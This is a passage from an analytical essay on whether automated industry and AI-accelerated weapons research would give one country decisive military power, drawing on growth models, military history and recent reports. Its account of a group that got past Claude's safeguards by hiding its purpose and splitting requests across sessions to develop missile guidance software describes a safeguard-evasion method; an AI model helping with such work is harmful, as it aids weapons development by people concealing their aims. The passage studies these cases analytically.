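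Raw materials look like a weaker objection. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect. Binder checks each of the main metals and finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Copper is the hardest case, because miners already work ore with about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900, and an economy ten times as large would push them toward ore from which the metal is extremely costly to extract. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

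The main shortage would be oil, because building four times today's stock of equipment by present methods would use up most of it. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Switching the economy to solar power with four hours of battery storage would raise the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear power would raise it to 17. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. His essay, which uses today's costs, puts the doubling time of a fully electric economy closer to two years.

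Governments could also forbid the robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow their spread but doubts it could stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its owner vastly richer. If one American state refused the factories, a neighbouring state would take them, and if the United States refused, China might still build them. He similarly argues that a few years' delay from diffusion, the time organisations take to adopt a new technology, hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

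Both replies better support the claim that an industrial explosion will happen somewhere than the claim that one country will win it. If automated industry can be built almost anywhere, the leader's rivals may soon have it too. And a delay of a few years, which hardly matters to a forecast for the century, could be longer than the leader's head start.

The case depends mostly on the assumption that AI able to do every remote job could also do every job in physical production. Changing the cost of robots, the price of ore or the time it takes to build a factory moves the doubling time by months, but if robots could not do some essential part of the work, growth would eventually stop compounding. Binder argues for the assumption on the grounds that remote work such as mechanical engineering and animation already demands spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that the machinery is good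 enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them.

The remote-controlled arms show that a machine under skilled control can do delicate work. They are weaker evidence that it can do so quickly and cheaply because, as Binder says, people used them only where nobody could be physically present. Binder also writes that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and he allows that this prediction may be right. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, which seems fair.

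### From output to military power

War planners paid for Leontief's tables because they wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, so a state with an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from shells to drones. It would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with enough raw materials could then field more firepower than a much larger one.

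The same change would weaken a check on rulers at home. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has helped keep them accountable. A small group that controlled the machines could do without most of the population.

How far ahead a leader gets depends on its head start and the doubling time. If two economies start at the same size and grow in the same way, but one begins *h* years earlier, its output is eventually 2^(h/T) times the other's, where *T* is the doubling time in years. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the output.

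| Doubling time | Output ratio after a 6-month head start | After 9 months | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.8 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 months | 4 | 8 | 256 | 4,096 |

American AI laboratories seem to lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. At Binder's doubling time of one year, that lead would therefore give the United States only 1.4 to 1.7 times the output of an otherwise equal rival, which is useful in a long war but far from overwhelming. To dwarf every other economy, a country needs either a head start of many years or the much shorter doubling times that come from learning curves and nanotechnology.

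Even the fourfold lead takes time to appear, because of the start-up years. Binder finds that energy production cannot double within two years of full automation, whatever the investment. So when a rival two years behind begins, the leader's economy as a whole is less than twice its original size, although it already has far more robots and machine tools. In the version where plants run around the clock and construction takes no time, the leader reaches eight times its original energy production after 4.9 years. By then the rival has reached about two and a half times its own original production, so the ratio is roughly three.

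The leader also has to choose between weapons and growth, since factories used to make drones can't be used to make more factories. In Binder's example of two equal countries, one reinvests everything while the other consumes half its output, and after two years the first produces twice as much. Spending half of output on arms would slow a country's growth just as much as consuming it. A leader that expects to fight soon must start arming before its industry has grown much, but waiting gives rivals time to start building up their own industry.

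Forethought's podcast suggests that a smaller lead in output might be enough, because twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, which would bring military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, so a country with twice the output might look like its rival three decades later. The comparison works only if the extra output comes from better technology, as much of it does in ordinary growth. In Binder's model none of it does, so twice the output means twice as many of the same tanks, whereas the coalition won the Gulf War because its equipment was better. To get a 30-year lead in quality from an industrial explosion, the leader would also have to automate weapons research.

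## The case that better technology will not decide the contest

Many specialists accept that AI could greatly speed up research but doubt that the leader would end up in control of its rivals. Their doubts concern what happens after a breakthrough, when opponents react and an army has to learn to use the new technology.

In the Perry World House essay on international security and artificial general intelligence, the political scientist Alex Weisiger supposes that one country has built AGI and asks what that country would gain in war. An AGI could make decisions better and faster than people. Weisiger expects real advantages from both the quality and the speed, but doubts that they would decide a war between great powers.

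Better decisions give a limited advantage because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take one of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. If the French and British generals had realised sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might pick the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Against prepared troops who spread out under cover and give up ground to gain time, an AGI could find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

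This argument is convincing about intelligence alone, but it is weaker against a leader whose automated researchers have also given it better weapons or more of them, because an attacker with enough drones can attack along both roads at once.

Weisiger concedes that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed, or sensors that left nowhere to hide, might remove the obstacles that now make attacking so hard. But in Ukraine both sides have countered new drones with jamming and simple nets, and whatever gives one side an edge becomes an obvious target for the other. An army that used AGI would therefore lose equipment constantly, and could fight only as fast as factories replaced it. Automated factories would replace it faster, so this part of the sceptical case holds only if the industrial explosion is slow or the rival has one too.

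Weisiger thinks AGI could outperform people by a wider margin in cyberspace. But Russia has not disabled Ukraine with cyberattacks, despite having every reason to use its full cyber arsenal. Many critical systems also have no connection to outside networks, and Weisiger sees no reliable way for an AGI to reach them. The Stuxnet worm did reach Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB sticks, but its makers spent years preparing an attack on one site, and disarming a nuclear power would require similar attacks on all of its forces at once.

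If the advantages of being first are this modest, governments have little reason to race in secret or to attack a rival that is about to succeed. Weisiger adds that they may still do so if they believe the bolder claims about those advantages.

### How armies use their weapons

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that in conventional war, how an army uses its equipment matters more than the equipment itself. Since about 1900, weapons have been deadly enough to destroy any force that stands in the open. Armies survive by dispersing, hiding, moving in small groups under covering fire, and holding reserves well behind the front. A new weapon does little damage to an army that does all this, but it can annihilate one that doesn't.

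Biddle explained the 1991 Gulf War this way in a 1996 article. Iraqi crews had piled loose sand around their tanks, which stopped no shells and showed the coalition where the tanks were, and they had posted few lookouts. American gunsights and guided weapons made these mistakes deadly. But the US Marines fought largely with older tanks that lacked the best sights and armour, and they also lost very few of them. If Biddle is right, a more skilful opponent would have suffered much less, even against the 20-to-30-year technological lead that Aschenbrenner describes.

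In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle compared losses in Ukraine with those in earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113% of its tanks in 1943 alone, counting replacements, and Britain lost 98% of its starting tanks in four days at the Battle of Amiens in 1918. Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. The figure of eight relies on Ukraine's own count of Russian losses, which is probably too high, so the true rate may be even closer to the earlier ones.

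Biddle describes the increase as steady, at about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. A three-year head start with research running ten times as fast gives a technological lead of at most 27 years. On Biddle's trend, that lead would raise the rate only from 8 to about 9.4.

However, the trend compares each generation of weapons with the defences of its own time. An army 27 years ahead would face defences 27 years out of date, at least until the other side adapted. Biddle's figures show how much adaptation can achieve when both sides have time. After the United States gave Ukraine guided HIMARS rockets in June 2022, the Russians learned to jam the satellite signals that steer the rockets. Copying a tactic or jamming a known signal may take months, but countering a weapon that works on an unfamiliar principle could take much longer.

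The war has also changed since Biddle wrote. In 2023 some observers attributed 80 to 90% of Ukrainian casualties to artillery. The Carnegie Endowment (January 2026) cited an estimate that linked about 70% of casualties in the war to drones. One weapon can evidently displace another within three years, but skill in using it still seems to matter a great deal. In *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz mentions reports that American units did badly against Ukrainian drone units in an exercise in Germany, although the American army is far richer.

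### How technology spreads through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, extends the argument from armies to economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries overtake others by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day. But the United States became the leading economy because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and its colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computing spread more widely.

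Pruet and colleagues similarly find that general advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Their examples include the marine chronometer, which let navigators find their longitude, and the steamship and quinine, which carried European armies into places they could not reach before. These examples only partly support the sceptics, because the technologies did help some countries dominate others, although this took decades and the victims were much weaker.

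AI might also avoid the constraint that Ding considers most important. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because each factory needed engineers who understood them, and a country had to train those engineers. An AI system that can do an engineer's work would supply that expertise itself. Factories would still have to change their routines, but they would no longer have to wait for a new generation of engineers to graduate.

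The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on those routines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from making useful products and from getting those products adopted, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their buildings and workforce around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

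The evidence since then is mixed. People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. According to Pruet and colleagues, roughly one person in ten was using large AI models by February 2026, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models at about twice the earlier pace suggests that a company whose staff understand AI can reorganise around it quickly. But armies are large, old and rightly afraid of mistakes. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats integration rather than invention as the real test of military innovation. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, blames institutions rather than technology for America's slow adaptation to military AI.

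### From a working drone to a fielded force

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which Carnegie published in August, gives the most detailed account of these delays. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a test case and interviewed people from the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, the defence industry and universities. The study groups the obstacles to building a force that can fight with a given technology into eight bottlenecks.

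Steckler asks which of these a major war would loosen but does not rank them by how much AI could help. The right-hand column is an inference from the cases.

| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's cases | Could AI ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Yes, largely, although data from real battlefields are scarce |
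| Culture | The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones that units left behind when they deployed | Hardly |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Partly: AI can prepare the paperwork, but officials have to agree |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Hardly |
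| Industry | The United States depends on China for drone batteries and rare earths | Yes, if robots can build and run the missing factories |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Partly |
| Integration | Ukrainian drone pilots need about three months of training to be minimally effective | Partly: autonomous drones need fewer pilots, but units still need new tactics and supply lines |
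| Human oversight | Pilots have waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | As far as commanders allow |

Ukrainian drones with AI-assisted navigation reach their targets 70 to 80% of the time, up from 10 to 20%, and one company sells a guidance module for $300. But a leader in AI could not just put its best model on every drone. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* points out that the most capable models need computing power outside the drone, which makes the drone dependent on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Models small enough to run on board can do less.

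Software spreads faster than hardware. Steckler reports that the American targeting system Maven raised the number of targets staff could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and then to 5,000 after Anthropic's Claude was added. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. By then, something other than choosing targets evidently limited the pace, perhaps aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Steckler also notes that American forces struggled to achieve the bombing's strategic aims.

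An equal delay on both sides postpones the leader's advantage but does not shorten it. If the leader finishes a design *h* months before its rival, and the two need *L* and *R* months to put it into service, the leader's advantage in the field lasts *h* + *R* − *L* months. With equal delays, a nine-month head start in design gives the leader nine months in the field. With the same head start, if the leader needs two years and the rival only one, the rival fields the weapon three months earlier. For this reason Steckler, drawing on Ding's work, worries that China has invested in the means to spread technology and that the United States lacks them.

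War would remove some of the delay. Steckler expects political resistance to collapse first and bureaucracy soon after. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But urgency can't supply batteries when the factories to make them haven't been built, and rushing can cause losses. The American B-29 bomber of the Second World War went into production before testing had finished, and more B-29s were lost to engine trouble than to enemy fire. A leader that planned to strike first would have to make most of these changes in peacetime, when resistance to them is greatest.

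The study covers one country and mostly one kind of weapon, and the American military has had few recent rivals to force it to change. A leader with strong AI might also avoid several of the bottlenecks by building a new, largely autonomous force alongside the old one, with no pilots to retrain. The study's fastest American case gives this idea some support. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But it was a simple design that the company had reverse-engineered from an Iranian one.

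### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle counts the atom bomb among six inventions that led military thinkers to overestimate how much war would change. America's four-year monopoly on the bomb is also the closest thing to a historical test of the argument for decisive weapons.

Japan surrendered within days of the two atomic attacks of August 1945, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The American monopoly on atomic bombs achieved much less against the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. At a meeting in London that September, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and conceded little. The Soviet Union then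 rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The United States responded with an airlift and sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but not the ones modified to carry atomic bombs.

The usual reply is that the United States had very few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could drop them. The stockpile doubled every six or seven months on average, about as fast as robot numbers would grow in the more optimistic forecasts, but it was still small after three years because it had started from almost nothing. A leader in automated research would face the same problem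 with any weapon its existing factories could not make.

More bombs might not have been enough either. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but not surrender. It thought Soviet troops would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. Bombing cities would not disarm the Soviet army, which could therefore deter the United States by threatening its allies.

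President Truman also refused calls for a preventive war, so it is unknown whether a more ruthless government would have succeeded. Still, a four-year monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did not bring domination by itself. A future leader might have factories that could fill its arsenal in months and weapons that could find and destroy an opponent's forces, and the American experience is weak evidence of how such a contest would end. Truman's restraint is also weak evidence of what a dictator or a small group in control of a company would do.

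The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than the United States expected. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets, with some help from spies, tested one the following month. If the American government had decided to wait for a larger stockpile before using its advantage, it would have waited too long.

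## How much AI speeds up weapons development

A short head start becomes a long technological lead only if weapons programmes speed up a great deal. The scenario Aschenbrenner describes, a century of military progress in less than a decade, would require them to run more than ten times as fast as today. Extra researchers can speed up thinking work such as design and analysis, but they do much less to speed up building and testing prototypes.

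### How slow steps limit the whole programme

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, four for design and six for building and testing. If AI makes design 20 times faster, design takes 0.2 years, but the physical work still takes six. The whole programme then takes 6.2 years, about 1.6 times as fast as before. If simulation also replaces half of the physical work, the total falls to 3.2 years, about three times as fast as the original programme.

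More generally, suppose that design takes *D* years and physical work takes *P* years, and that AI speeds them up by factors of *s* and *q*. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of

k = (D + P) / (D/s + P/q)

Computer engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. The table applies it to programmes with different amounts of physical work, assuming that design becomes 20 times faster in each one.

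| Physical share of the original programme | Overall speed-up if physical work takes as long as before | Overall speed-up if it takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 6.9 times | 10.5 times |
| 30% | 3.0 times | 5.4 times |
| 60% (the example) | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |

These differences greatly affect the size of a lead. A nine-month head start in automation puts the leader almost seven years ahead if development runs at ten times the old pace, about a year and seven months ahead at 3.1 times, and less than six months ahead at 1.6 times. To finish the ten-year programme in one year, the leader would have to fit six years of physical work into about ten months.

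The calculation assumes that testing follows design and that neither can replace the other, so no amount of design labour could make the ten-year programme more than 1.7 times as fast. On Cotra's more generous assumption that labour can partly replace experiments, a hundred times the labour would give ten times the pace.

Better design work can replace some testing. Suppose the six years of physical work consist of three two-year rounds, and in each round engineers build a prototype, test it and correct what went wrong. If better designs succeed in the second round, the programme saves two years even though no test has become shorter. Cheap automated researchers could also prepare ten designs at once so that the programme could keep the best. If there were enough test sites for all ten, this would produce a better weapon, but not an earlier one.

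The example can also overstate the speedup. A faster design step saves no time if the programme is waiting for something else, and procurement and fielding add delays after the weapon works.

### Cryptography

The clearest case of AI research producing a discovery that matters for security comes from cryptography, which needs no factory or test range. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks that researchers found with the company's Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects any system in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model did the HAWK research in about 60 hours.

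Checking such results can be quick too. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an existing attack faster. Even in pure mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof, experts often still have to check that the theorem states what was intended, and this can be slow.

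On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

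The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes a National Security Agency (NSA) notice that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the NSA and two other US federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if an attack is so expensive that only a state would use it, and only against a few valuable targets.

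This is strong evidence that AI can help make important discoveries in a field where almost all the work is thinking. It doesn't show how much AI sped up the work, because the companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines. Outsiders can't tell how long people would have needed to find the same weaknesses, or how much the companies' own researchers contributed.

The repair may well take longer than the discovery did. Chan and colleagues expect that digital attack and defence can keep pace with each other, since both can move at the speed of AI. In this case the defence already exists, but organisations have to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their target for finishing the move of their own systems from several years from now to the first half of 2027. A state that made such a discovery and kept it secret might be able to read valuable messages until its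 targets changed their systems.

That would be a large advantage in intelligence, but it would not by itself stop a nuclear power from retaliating. It might not last long either, because two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months.

### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

Experiments with living cells produced a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best available models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off.

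Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did get somewhat further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

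Judging by the chat records, AI may have helped so little partly because the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a harder task, although they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to carry out a technique by hand.

AI helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology tests. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they are only loosely comparable, but the difference fits the view that AI supplies knowledge more easily than manual skill.

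Hong and colleagues ran the best-designed experiment among the evidence on physical work, but it tested how much AI helps novices, which is a narrower question than how much it helps states. A state's weapons laboratory employs experts, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked and might get more out of AI's help with planning. The experiment also used models from mid-2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't say the same of its current models.

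Anthropic also describes an unauthorised reseller's service through which Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for risky virus research in about an hour. This saves a lot of time on paperwork, but researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and animals to respond.

### Software for drones and missiles

Modern weapons depend on software, which AI writes well, but engineers eventually have to test that software in a real machine. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reported how well several models could write flight software for a simulated drone. Each model received written instructions and a limited number of simulated flights. After each flight, it could see what had happened and revise its code.

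The results depended heavily on the task's difficulty. Software written by Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of flights. The rate fell to 47% when the vehicle was moving and to 8% when it was hard to see against the background. No model succeeded consistently against camouflage, decoys or evasive driving. Software written by Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit the target on 15% of flights in the easiest version and almost none in the others.

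Opus 5 was the only model to write its own small simulation of the drone and try its code there before using up a flight. Anthropic thinks this may have been the main reason it did best. This is a small example of reasoning replacing tests, which bears directly on the bottleneck calculation. However, the flights Opus 5 saved were themselves simulated, and Anthropic says nothing can substitute for hardware testing when a weapon has to work reliably on a battlefield. It also says materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now.

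Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum because the models worked without internet access or human help. The tests don't measure how much time a model would save a team of engineers.

Evidence from actual weapons programmes comes mainly from Anthropic's misuse report. In the most serious case, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write and test guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

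Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The members concealed what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it had linked to the group and shared information with governments and other companies. By then the group had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude, so the ban may have only slowed the work.

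The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because members asked Claude within hours to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It is unknown whether the fault was in the software, how far the two missile programmes had advanced, or how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The case is therefore good evidence that AI can do some of the work of scarce engineers, but weak evidence about how much sooner a weapon will be ready. In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier tells readers to "expect more of this". A reader objected that university rocket clubs already build comparable control systems without AI. If so, the software was never the hardest part of the programme, and developing it faster would bring the weapon forward by less than if it had been.

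Three other groups in the report used Claude for weapons software or plans:

- In Russia, freelancers wrote software for a drone swarm, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.
- Someone in China, probably connected with a defence manufacturer, drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Claude played a hostile reviewer between drafts.
- A Chinese military researcher produced 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed its default scenario to targets in Taiwan.

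All four groups already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. Claude sped up their writing and programming, but the report doesn't show that any of them got a finished weapon sooner. Anthropic also selected these cases for being notable, so they are weak evidence of how common or successful such work is.

The models seem to be improving quickly. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview that the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

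### Weapons laboratories in the United States and China

States have the test sites, materials and experienced staff that a small group lacks, so their laboratories would be the best place to look for a large speed-up. But most of what they have published describes aims.

The American effort is already well under way. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025. By August it was running OpenAI's reasoning models there, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the laboratory. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. NNSA lists faster development of nuclear weapons among its goals.

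The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* describes the government's hope that AI will automate much of the work of designing, simulating, testing and certifying conventional and nuclear weapons, and cut development "from years to months". Cutting a five-year programme to six months would make it ten times as fast. If 60% of that programme were physical work, as in the example above, that work would have to go more than seven times as fast, even if design went 20 times as fast.

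The department calls large metal castings and forgings "a key bottleneck" and says that limited testing capacity at experimental facilities slows nuclear weapons work. Part of its solution is to use AI to choose the most informative experiments and plan them better, so that laboratories learn more from each one. In the formula, this would raise *q* without making any machine run faster.

Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes several planned uses. AI would search decades of old test results, some of them in handwritten notes or on photographic film. It would also help schedule and steer experiments, such as those at Los Alamos that take x-ray films of imploding mock materials, and improve the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers. The plans involve no new nuclear tests for now. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University,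 says that "AI is just another way of doing computers" and sees the programme as a continuation of earlier work.

Nuclear weapons are a favourable case for simulation. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its scientists have relied on computer models that they can check against the results of earlier tests. No such results exist for a weapon that works on a new principle. Simulation is therefore likely to save the most time on improvements to familiar weapons and the least on the unforeseen inventions that Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. emphasise.

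Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a fact sheet from August, promises faster design, experiments and production if the government keeps investing, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work has become. The fact sheet is weak evidence either way, because the laboratory has reason to promote its plans and would probably keep a real breakthrough secret.

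Chinese claims are bolder and harder to check. In a May 2026 South China Morning Post headline, scientists said AI was "massively increasing" the speed of China's weapons development. But according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, language models still largely can't be used for sensitive weapons work, because the Chinese defence system keeps its networks physically separate from the internet. Many of the experiments are still exploratory and use only non-sensitive research.

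That obstacle is probably temporary. Los Alamos got around it by running the models on its own classified machine. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences had also connected the software to a model on an internal network.

Asia Times reported that a Chinese ship design centre had used AI to design a warship's electrical systems in one day, a task that would take people with the best computer tools 300 days. If the report is accurate, AI made that step 300 times as fast. But if the whole ship took five years to design and build, saving 299 days would make the project only about 1.2 times as fast, and only if everyone else had been waiting for the electrical design.

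Another early report from China concerned AI that could supposedly design hypersonic weapons by itself. However, Chen's article in the South China Morning Post describes a system that identified most of the shock waves in wind tunnel tests. This made the results easier to analyze, but people still had to run the tests.

### Which fields are mostly thought and which are mostly testing

The evidence suggests a rough division of military research. Each field's place in the table is a judgement, since no one has measured the shares.

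| Field | Work that AI can do on a computer | Work that remains physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly thought** | | |
| Cryptography | Finding attacks and checking most of them | Intercepting the messages |
| Cyber operations | Finding weaknesses in software and writing tools | Reaching isolated networks |
| Intelligence analysis and planning software | Nearly all of it | Collecting data and trying the software in the field |
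| **Mixed** | | |
| Small drones | Flight software and much of the design | Frequent, cheap test flights |
| **Mostly testing** | | |
| Biology | Planning experiments and analysing results | Growing cells and observing animals |
| Submarine detection | Searching for materials and processing signals | Building sensors and trying them at sea |
| Large missiles and missile defence | Design and guidance software | Expensive test firings |
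| Nuclear warheads | Simulation and the study of old tests | Castings, experiments and production |

A tenfold speed-up is plausible in fields where most of the work is thinking, and may already have happened for some tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a collection of simulated social media posts that would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. In fields where most of the work is testing, a speed-up of roughly 1.6 to 3 times, as in the ten-year example, seems more likely while people still do the physical work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

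How long each test takes matters as much as whether a weapon needs testing at all. If engineers can build, fly and correct a small drone in a day, they can complete 100 rounds in a little over three months. But 100 rounds would take 50 years if each took six months, as it might for a large missile. AI is therefore likely to speed up work on drones much more than work on missiles or warheads, even though drones also need flight tests.

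This division weakens the argument that automated research could soon produce decisive weapons. Progress is likely to be fastest in cryptography and cyber operations, but advances there may not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Developing systems that could track every submarine or stop every warhead would require far more physical testing.

Robots could change these estimates by speeding up the physical work. If test sites and workshops ran around the clock instead of eight hours a day, the six physical years in the example could shrink to two. With design 20 times faster, the programme would then take 2.2 years, making it about four and a half times faster than the original. Robots could also build more prototypes and test sites, though cells would grow no faster and castings would still need time to cool.

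## How fast robot production can grow

Binder's economy doubles every year or so because robots do every job in it from the first day. In reality, human workers would first have to build those robots in factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long that would take. They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that buyers want as many as factories can make.

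Denain and Rivière look at how quickly manufacturers raised output of other complicated goods when a war or similar shock made demand jump. They also count the factories and components that robots need and work out which would run short first. In both methods, ordinary engineers and workers run the factories. The study leaves out robots building other robots, because that would matter only once many capable robots were already at work. It therefore covers the years before an industrial explosion could start.

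### Robot output in 2025

| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
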